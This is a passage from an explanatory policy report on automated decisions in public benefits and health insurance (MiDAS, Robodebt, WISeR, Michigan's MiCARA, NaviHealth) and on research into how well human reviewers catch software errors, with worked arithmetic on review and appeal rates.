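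The system created many of the discrepancies itself by averaging people's income instead of looking at each paycheck. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. The system divides her $6,500 in quarterly wages by 13 and assigns her $500 for every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing.

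The Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights* tells states that they generally may not spread a quarter's wages across its weeks in this way when they lack the information to assign the wages to particular weeks. A caseworker with one pay stub could have seen the problem, but most decisions took effect without human review.

The agency demanded about five times the benefits it had paid, so a person who had received $300 a week for eight weeks would face a demand for $12,000. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the agency seized wages and tax refunds to collect, and that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy. The system accused about 40,000 people, and 93 percent of the 22,000 findings that the state first reviewed were wrong.

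Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, told States Newsroom that a person would look at a case only if the claimant appealed to an administrative law judge. Even then, she said, nobody could explain the system's finding, which made the judge's review meaningless. After nearly a decade of litigation, more than 8,000 people shared a $20 million settlement, an average of less than $2,500 each. Contractors who designed the system paid $180,000 in a federal settlement.

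According to the agency's completed review, published in 2017, 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer made alone were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. But 44 percent is still a terrible error rate for decisions involving staff, and a reviewer who checks a claimant's report against the same false average will keep wrongly finding fraud.

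#### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, assessed people's earnings by the fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. Under a scheme later known as Robodebt, which reached full scale in 2016, software compared the two. Anyone whose figures didn't match had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they couldn't, the software divided the annual earnings by 26 and calculated a debt from the result.

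Staff had previously examined mismatches and could ask an employer for payroll records. Without that step, Centrelink went from sending about 20,000 letters a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The change also reversed the burden of proof. People had to disprove Centrelink's estimate of their earnings or pay, even though Centrelink had never established what they earned in a given fortnight.

Deanna Amato received a demand for more than A$2,500, and the government took her tax refund as part payment. After she sued, Centrelink got the records from her employers and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not prove her debt.

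Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, had reached the same conclusion in individual cases in 2017. The government neither challenged his decisions nor changed the scheme, so the appeals helped only the people who brought them.

Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis and collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A Royal Commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

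A reviewer would have prevented this only if they had to find evidence of fortnightly earnings before sending a demand. An employee who just checked that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved nearly all of the debts.

#### Frozen payments in California

California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's fraud model had marked as suspicious, and 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. A rule requiring human review of every denial would not have covered these claims, because the agency had not yet made a decision on them. For someone who needs the money for rent, a stopped payment has the same effect as a denial, so the agency should have a person review each stop before it takes effect, or within a day or two afterward if the risk of fraud is urgent.

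### Rules that reserve decisions to public employees

Some American benefit programmes already restrict who may decide a claim. Merit staffing rules limit automation by reserving certain work for government employees whom the agency hires for their ability and protects from political pressure. Congress added the requirement to the Social Security Act in 1939, after reports that payments were weeks late and that states were giving the jobs to political appointees.

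A January 2021 Department of Labor letter on unemployment insurance reserves four tasks for merit staff: advising a claimant on eligibility, analysing the facts to reach a decision, making the decision, and directly supervising the people who do any of this. The letter also says findings of fraud or overpayment "may not be made using automated systems", which would rule out most of what MiDAS did. But a 2012 handbook from the same department lets software decide some issues if the facts lead to only one conclusion.

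The SNAP rules are no clearer. Under the regulation, only merit staff may interview applicants or certify them for benefits. A USDA-commissioned study interpreted this to mean that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation doesn't use those words. Yet USDA has accepted a Texas program that automatically sends a notice of adverse action to a person living alone when official death records match the case exactly. That is probably a sensible use of automation, but it's hard to reconcile with the study's interpretation.

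#### The argument that merit staffing blocks useful automation

Ho and colleagues argue that these contradictions force states to break one federal rule or another. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. A state in that position could miss payment deadlines or automate work that the staffing rules might reserve for humans, and many states automated.

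The uncertainty also makes it harder for states to learn from each other, since a state has little reason to tell federal officials about a tool that may be illegal. And the rules can cancel much of the benefit of automation. A USDA summary of software "bots" in SNAP notes that a worker who must check each update still has the same number of tasks, though each may take less time.

Their alternative is to require an agency to measure whether a person or a system poses the greater risk of wrongly taking a benefit away, and to give merit staff a role in the testing. This is a good argument for letting software approve clear cases and prepare files. It is weaker for denials, because a faulty rule can refuse thousands of people before anyone has finished an evaluation; MiDAS, for example, ran for about two years.

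The argument does expose a weakness in merit staffing, because the rules specify who must decide but not what that person must examine. Public employees made the SNAP denials that were wrong or lacked proper notice nearly half the time.

The SNAP rule may now loosen in a different way. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) announced in May that the department was reviewing the requirement, and invited states to test using non-merit staff to certify applicants. This would let contractors' employees replace public employees. A person would still make the decision, but her protection from pressure would depend on her employer's contract.

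### Laws that reserve medical denials to clinicians

States have written a similar rule for health insurers, which often require a doctor to get approval before treating a patient. Several laws now stop software from refusing that approval on the ground that the care is not medically necessary:

- **California**, since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional to decide, and forbids AI to deny, delay or change care on this ground.
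- **Texas**, under a 2025 law, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly".
- **Arizona**, since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

A doctor who approves the software's recommendation after a glance might satisfy a law that only requires a physician to make the decision, but the insurer would have more trouble defending that approval under the wording of Arizona's law. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) discusses the types of federal and state protection.

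An agency should check whether its state's law covers the private plans that deliver much of Medicaid. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 438.210, already requires those plans to have someone with appropriate expertise make any decision to refuse a service or approve less of it than requested. None of these rules would help Denise, whose dispute is about hours of work. They also generally don't cover a state's refusal to classify someone as medically frail, because they concern treatment rather than eligibility, even though that refusal is plainly a medical judgement.

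Clinician review also has a poor record in one large programme. Medicare Advantage insurers must have a physician or other suitable professional review a refusal based on medical necessity before they issue it. Yet according to Representative DelBene's office (2026), a 2026 inspector general's report found that 95 percent of appeals against refusals of post-acute care, the rehabilitation and nursing that people need after leaving hospital, succeeded. That rate excludes refusals that nobody appealed, but the clinicians probably did not examine the appealed cases carefully the first time.

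### The WISeR pilot in Medicare

The federal government is now testing human review of denials on a large scale. WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself, it requires advance approval for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies handle the requests and may use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

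The companies' pay depends partly on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, so they can earn more by refusing more. CMS tried to balance this by taking back the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. A doctor can resubmit a refused request, but if the patient goes without the treatment, there can be no appeal to trigger the repayment.

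#### Early results

Early figures from Texas suggest that clinician review changes outcomes. About 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and the rate rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the Washington Post. Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the initial check. If the pilot had allowed automatic denials, all 38 would have been denied. The figures cover one state over a short period and don't show whether the 16 remaining denials were correct.

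The review also took time. At the University of Washington's hospital system, urgent approvals went from taking one day to taking 15 to 20, according to Senator Cantwell's office. The office opposes the pilot, and one hospital system may not be typical, but CMS also wrote to four of the six companies between January and March with concerns about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the letters by suing. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages from the same lawsuit, which includes reports of harm to patients.

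The best evidence so far on the pilot's effect is a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the pilot states relative to other states, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that services outside the pilot showed no significant change.

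CMS chose services that it considers prone to overuse, so it may have wanted some of that fall in use. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the study cannot show whether patients needed the care they went without. Some doctors may have stopped requesting authorization, which would leave no denial for a clinician to review. To find the patients affected, CMS would have to sample people with the relevant conditions whose doctors never made a request.

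The pilot continues. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July against ending it.

### Michigan's MiCARA as a test case

Michigan's health department is also trying AI in food aid. Its Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with fixed rules to flag possible errors in SNAP cases before approval. The state says an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision.

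Michigan has a strong financial motive to lower its SNAP payment error rate. The rate was 9.89 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, and rates of that size could cost the state about $300 million, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). The rate counts benefits paid to people who don't qualify, but not benefits wrongly refused to people who do. A caseworker could therefore add to the state's bill by clearing a doubtful flag, but not by wrongly denying the claim.

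#### The reported results

David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months and had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. According to Michigan Public, he tied the $150,000 to about 1,500 of those cases, or about $100 per case. News reports often pair it with all 17,500 cases instead, which gives about $9 per case.

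Neither figure measures how well the tool works. The errors were "potential", and the state has not said how many its staff confirmed or how many involved paying a household too little. Blake reports that officials have also not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

In July 2026, the ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) requested records that would fill some of the gaps. Among other things, it asked:

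- whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output;
- how many of the applications it reads end in approval, denial or a different amount;
- how accurate it is for people with limited English or incomplete documents;
- what the state tells applicants about it;
- whether USDA approved it.

Answering the last question could also answer several of the others. USDA requires states to get approval before they use AI in SNAP, and states must explain in their application how they will monitor accuracy and audit the tool's individual actions for an appeal. If Michigan applied, it should already have much of this in writing.

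#### Nevada's monthly scores

Nevada has workers review SNAP decisions after they are made. Software from SAS scores the state's existing decisions every month, and workers investigate the cases most likely to be wrong or with the most money at stake. SAS reports that they found $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results. SAS, which sells the software, gives no matching figure for underpayments. A household wrongly flagged in Nevada is already receiving food aid and generally has a right to advance notice before a cut, whereas a new applicant wrongly flagged in Michigan has no benefit to keep while a worker resolves the flag.

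#### Is the caseworker's decision independent?

Michigan says that a specialist makes every decision, but this only describes who is responsible. To learn whether specialists use their own judgement, the state would need to know what they would have decided without the flag.

An agency could run an experiment to test whether flags influence caseworkers' decisions. It would take 400 flagged applications and, for a random half, hide the flag until the caseworker has recorded a provisional decision. The caseworker would then see the flag before anything goes to the applicant. If caseworkers deny or reduce 60 of the 200 claims with a visible flag, and 24 of the other 200 before seeing the flag, then the flag has raised the rate from 12 to 30 percent, a difference of 18 points with a margin of error of about 8.

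That would prove that the flag influences caseworkers, as intended. The next step is to have experienced staff decide all 400 cases again from the original documents, without knowing which had a visible flag. If most of the additional denials and cuts are correct, MiCARA is finding real errors that caseworkers miss. If most are wrong, the caseworkers are deferring to it.

The state should also look at what a caseworker has to do to disagree with a flag. If she can accept it with one click but must write a paragraph to clear it, the design pushes her towards accepting it. And the state would have to count the flagged applications that close over a missing document, as Denise's did, because no caseworker decides whether those households are eligible.

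## How well human reviewers catch the system's errors

Researchers have tested how people respond to a computer's advice in schools, child protection, hiring, lending and job centres, but seldom in benefits offices. The results vary widely. Reviewers seem to do best when they have information that the computer lacks or has got wrong.

### Officials who disagreed with the computer

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on how people use advice about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more often than the expert's in the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904), so neither experiment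 showed that people trust computers too readily.

The second experiment did find selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

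These experiments compared trust in a computer with trust in an expert. They do not show that officials catch errors, because someone can defer equally to both.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real decisions. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The riskiest cases were flagged "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. For more than a year, the system miscalculated some of its inputs, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

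Staff investigated 66 percent of all the cases that carried a mandatory flag. Where the flag was there only because of the fault, they investigated 57 percent. They therefore overrode 43 percent of the mistaken flags, but also about a third of flags in general. The difference shows that they had some ability to tell good flags from bad ones, though not a great deal. (Overriding a correct flag was not always a mistake, since the score was only one of the things they had to consider.)

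Allegheny staff were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They corrected scores that were too high only in the top range. The results are therefore less encouraging for reviews of benefit denials, where reviewers look for cases in which the system has made a claimant look less eligible or more suspicious than she is.

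De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call themselves, could open the underlying records, and had learned the job before the scores existed. Denise's reviewer would have a similar advantage if she could open the photograph of the timesheet and had experience reading timesheets without software. Staff who join an agency after it automates may never get that experience.

Two later studies looked at child welfare teams in the United States. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned households so that workers saw risk scores for some and not for others. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21 percent lower when workers saw the scores. This suggests the arrangement as a whole worked well, but it doesn't show how often workers caught a bad score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond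 to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. If benefits staff do the same, a mistaken score of 95 will do far more harm than a mistaken 55.

Professionals may be better reviewers than the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks similar to their usual work. But a Florida caseworker with 16 minutes per case may resemble the online workers in one way, since both have a reason to hurry.

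### When a person and an AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

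| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, so an agency that cared only about performance should have used just that one. One team gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

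The experiments predate current language models, which outperform people at many more tasks than earlier systems did. A reviewer with the same information as a strong model is now more likely to be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. This strengthens the researcher Ben Green's criticism of laws that assume human oversight works.

A reviewer can still help if she has information the system lacks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people had supervised AI successfully, and found that these people had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not. A benefit reviewer can get such information by asking the claimant or, in Denise's case, by phoning the pantry.

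### Do reviewers correct discriminatory advice?

The European Commission's research centre tested human oversight of AI-supported decisions with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose one of two job or loan applicants in each of twelve rounds, and earned more by choosing people who performed well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay.

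Each professional worked alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a professional could see a man gain points and a woman lose them.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also shifted their choices away from Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove their own nationality bias.

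The reviewers did not follow the AI closely. Even when it clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They often rejected its advice, yet their decisions were still discriminatory, so frequent overrides do not prove that an agency's reviewers are correcting bias. In interviews afterwards, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

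Making hiring decisions in an experiment for a small payment differs from deciding who gets food aid. Benefits staff work under detailed legal rules, which should leave less room for personal preference, though a vague fraud flag restores some of that room.

### Caseworkers and language models

#### Wrong suggestions in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to benefits review so far, run between May and July 2025. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The questions were deliberately hard and drew on mistakes that government eligibility workers often make. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

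Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49 percent right. Those with a chatbot that was 96 to 100 percent accurate got 76 percent right, and those with one that was 53 to 73 percent accurate got 57 percent, so even the less accurate chatbots helped on average.

Caseworkers did worse when the chatbot was wrong, which the averages don't show. On easy questions, unaided caseworkers were right 75 percent of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion were right about 30 percent of the time. Most of the second group would presumably have answered correctly without the suggestion. Only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but accuracy also fell on medium and hard questions with wrong suggestions.

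The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They said they followed about 70 percent of suggestions, and the rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

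The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, they scored only 65 percent even when their chatbot was always right. A reviewer of denials who behaved like this would let wrong denials through and overturn some correct ones.

Several features of the study limit how far it applies to a benefits office. The participants advise applicants and do not decide claims. They also cover many programmes, so a SNAP specialist should know the rules better. They had no case file to check and were asked not to look anything up. More than a third failed an attention check, although their scores were not significantly lower. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a real chatbot tended to decline over time in a 14-week pilot with Los Angeles caseworkers, so the effect of a tool in its first week may not last.

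#### Drafted questions in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Colorado's unemployment insurance office ran with its own adjudicators. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them questions. The researchers built a language model to draft those questions. Eight adjudicators worked through real past claims, with the model one week and without it the next, and produced 788 sets of questions. The office's quality reviewers then compared sets without knowing who or what had written them.

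The model saved an average of four seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero, and did not improve quality overall. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, so asking staff whether they like a tool is not a reliable way for an agency to judge it.

They showed no sign of trusting the model blindly. They used its draft unchanged 22 percent of the time, discarded almost all of it 1 percent of the time, and edited it the rest of the time. The quality reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the model's own.

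This result is more encouraging than the one from Los Angeles, but the task was easier to supervise. An adjudicator can spot a weak question by reading it, but may need to check the evidence to tell a wrong denial from a correct one. The adjudicators also weren't under pressure from a backlog and knew that researchers were watching. Even the questions they wrote without the model were better than those the office had sent in the same cases. Reviewers preferred the trial version in 56 percent of comparisons and the original in 26 percent. Any catch rate from a trial like this would probably be higher than the rate in everyday work.

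Staff may also use a system's output for a purpose its designers did not intend. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, in order to shift effort towards people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the intended way.

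#### The missing study

None of these studies measured how many wrong denials eligibility workers catch before the letters go out. To find out, an agency would have to have its own staff review proposed denials from a current system, including some known to be wrong, at their normal pace and on their normal screens. Michigan's error rate for fraud findings that involved staff is a poor substitute because nobody knows how many other errors those staff had stopped.

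Agencies defend their systems by pointing to the human reviewer, so it matters that the share of errors reviewers catch is unknown. It could be one in ten or nine in ten.

### What explanations do to a reviewer

Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, adding an explanation, which is supposed to help a reviewer see where the system went wrong, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference.

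Recent experiments suggest that written explanations can make an AI more convincing without making its mistakes easier to see. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made people follow it more often, mostly when it was wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy.

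*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a November experiment, reported slightly more favourable results. It measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people either followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they made people more willing to follow the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so the share rose only because the AI was usually right. This improvement is of very little use to a reviewer whose job is to find the AI's errors.

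Practice may not make reviewers better at catching errors. Researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine on an experiment in which people kept following poor recommendations after several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked.

An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it gives the reviewer something to check. For example, she can check the figure 15 against the photograph of Denise's timesheet beside it. A sentence such as "The applicant's documented activities do not demonstrate sufficient engagement" gives her nothing to check and is well written, so she will probably agree with it. Gosciak and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots quote the policy manual word for word so that a caseworker can look up the passage, and they are now testing whether this improves accuracy. They warn that it depends on the caseworker having the time and motivation to look. For now,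 the principle is based more on common sense than on experiments with benefit files.

In the European Commission's study, the screen listed gender among the reasons for a grade, so reviewers could see the problem. They also needed to know that they should reject a grade based partly on gender, and to feel free to do so.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One popular proposal is to make the reviewer decide before she sees the system's output. The Los Angeles experiment gives an idea of what she would gain and lose. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers did as follows:

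| What they saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 38% |
| A wrong suggestion | 19% |
| A correct suggestion | 73% |

Hiding the system's output would have doubled the reviewers' accuracy when the system was wrong and roughly halved it when the system was right. Since most systems are right most of the time, hiding the output permanently would lose more accuracy than it gained. The proposal is to hide it only until the reviewer has committed to a decision, so that disagreements show which cases need a closer look. The experiment did not test showing the output afterwards, and a reviewer who then sees a different answer from the system may simply accept it.

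*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that revealed information in stages to separate the effect of the AI's prediction from that of its explanation. It concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, so a result from medical images or exam questions may not apply to income verification.

*Confirmation bias* tested ways of helping people who know that an AI is usually, but not always, right. None gave an overall advantage, but showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. In a benefits office, the software could print the best argument for approving each claim it proposes to deny. For Denise, that might be "The handwritten figure could be 25, which would make 85 hours."

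*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested giving users reasons supporting the AI's advice when their trust in the AI was low, and reasons against the advice when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent in experiments where members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. To use this method, an agency would need to track each reviewer's trust from case to case, and staff might well object to that.

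The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, which is a good reason to make rejecting a proposed denial as quick as accepting it.

Warnings that the AI can make mistakes cost almost nothing to add. But Gosciak and colleagues found little evidence in earlier research that such warnings work, and some risk that they also make people distrust correct advice.

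### What review achieves in 10,000 proposed denials

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 denials and 800 of them are wrong. Reviewers look at all 10,000 and catch 40 percent of the wrong ones, or 320, so 480 wrong denials are issued. If 10 percent of those 480 people appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, appeals correct about 38 denials and leave about 442 eligible people without the benefit.

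With *c* as the catch rate, *a* as the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *w* as the share of them who win, the number left is

800 × (1 − c) × (1 − a × w)

The 40 percent catch rate is an assumption. It is close to the rate in Allegheny, where staff overrode 43 percent of mistaken flags, and well above the rate in Los Angeles, where caseworkers answered correctly 19 percent of the time after a wrong suggestion.

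| Catch rate | Wrong denials sent | Corrected on appeal | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 800 | 64 | 736 |
| 20% | 640 | 51 | 589 |
| 40% | 480 | 38 | 442 |
| 60% | 320 | 26 | 294 |
| 80% | 160 | 13 | 147 |

Each increase of ten percentage points in the catch rate spares about 74 more people. With a catch rate of 40 percent, doubling the appeal rate from 10 to 20 percent would spare 38 more, as many as raising the catch rate by just over five points would. Few agencies could double their appeal rate.

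Fixing the system does more than explanations or human review. If better document reading cut wrong denials from 800 to 400, and reviewers still caught 40 percent, 221 people would be left with uncorrected denials instead of 442. To get the same result from review alone, reviewers would have to catch 70 percent.

Reviewers can also overturn correct denials. If they overturn 5 percent of the 9,200 correct denials, they approve 460 people who do not qualify, and these errors make up 59 percent of the 780 decisions they change. A wrong denial can do more harm, since it can leave someone without insulin, while a wrong approval mostly costs money. Still, at $200 a month each, the 460 wrong approvals would cost the programme $92,000 a month, and the claimants may later have to pay that money back.

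Correct denials outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one, so a small change in how often reviewers overturn correct denials affects many people. Suppose the agency tells its reviewers to be more generous, and they now catch 60 percent of the wrong denials but overturn 10 percent of the correct ones. They approve 160 more eligible people and 460 more ineligible ones, or nearly three ineligible people for each eligible one. That may still be worth doing for health cover. If the agency instead puts the timesheet on the screen, reviewers could catch more of the wrong denials without overturning more of the correct ones.

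The override rate doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors, because good and bad reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose 8 percent of denials are wrong. Reviewers who overturn 40 percent of the wrong denials and 5 percent of the correct ones change about 7.8 percent of all decisions. Reviewers who overturn 5 percent of the wrong denials and 8 percent of the correct ones also change about 7.8 percent, but they do more harm than good.

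The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the cost of having reviewers decide each case before they see the system's output. Suppose this adds ten minutes to each case and raises the catch rate from 40 to 60 percent, an improvement no study has yet shown in a benefits office. The agency would spend 1,667 more hours of staff time and catch 160 more wrong denials, or a little over ten hours for each. At $40 an hour, each additional wrong denial caught would cost about $417, roughly two months of a $200 monthly benefit.

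## Setting up the reviewer's job and measuring it

Giving reviewers ten extra minutes per case would achieve little if they could not open a timesheet like Denise's, or if their managers marked them down for disagreeing with the software. Neither Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nor Britain's test of meaningful involvement sets a minimum time per case or lists the documents a reviewer must see, so an agency has to set its own standards. The conditions below draw on the guide by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban and on what data protection regulators in Europe and Britain expect of a reviewer.

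| Condition | What an inspector can look at | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Rules on what a reviewer may change; staff appraisal forms | A manager must approve disagreement but not agreement |
| Information | The reviewer's screen with a real case open | A result or a score, without the documents behind it |
| Time | Logs of time per case; staffing figures | Reviewers confirm cases faster than anyone could read them |
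| Training | Course material; the list of known faults | Only a general warning that computers make mistakes |
| Recorded reasons | A sample of confirmed denials | Reviewers give a reason only when they disagree |

### Authority to disagree

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to write down how far a reviewer may depart from the system's output. Suppose a formula gives a disabled man 32 hours of care a week and the reviewer may add at most 10 percent. If he needs 46 hours, she cannot correct the decision however carefully she reads his file.

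A reviewer who formally has full authority can also lose it in practice because of a performance target. Former employees allege that this happened at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that manages nursing home care for private Medicare Advantage plans. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care she will need. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents in which NaviHealth instructed case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1 percent in 2023. Former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the additional days.

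NaviHealth applied the target to all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each of one case manager's 27 patients, the total would be 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than five days. A single patient who needed another week would put the case manager over the target unless someone else left earlier than predicted.

A physician made the final decision on each denial, but case managers assembled the records and chose whether to request more days. They told Ross and Herman that most of these requests failed. The case managers, who had spoken to the patients, therefore had a reason not to ask, and the physician who could have approved more days might never hear the argument for doing so.

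UnitedHealth calls the allegations false. It says that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, that the target was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look into the reasons.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed most of their claims but let two contract claims proceed, because the company's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. The company must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions,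 but not the source code.

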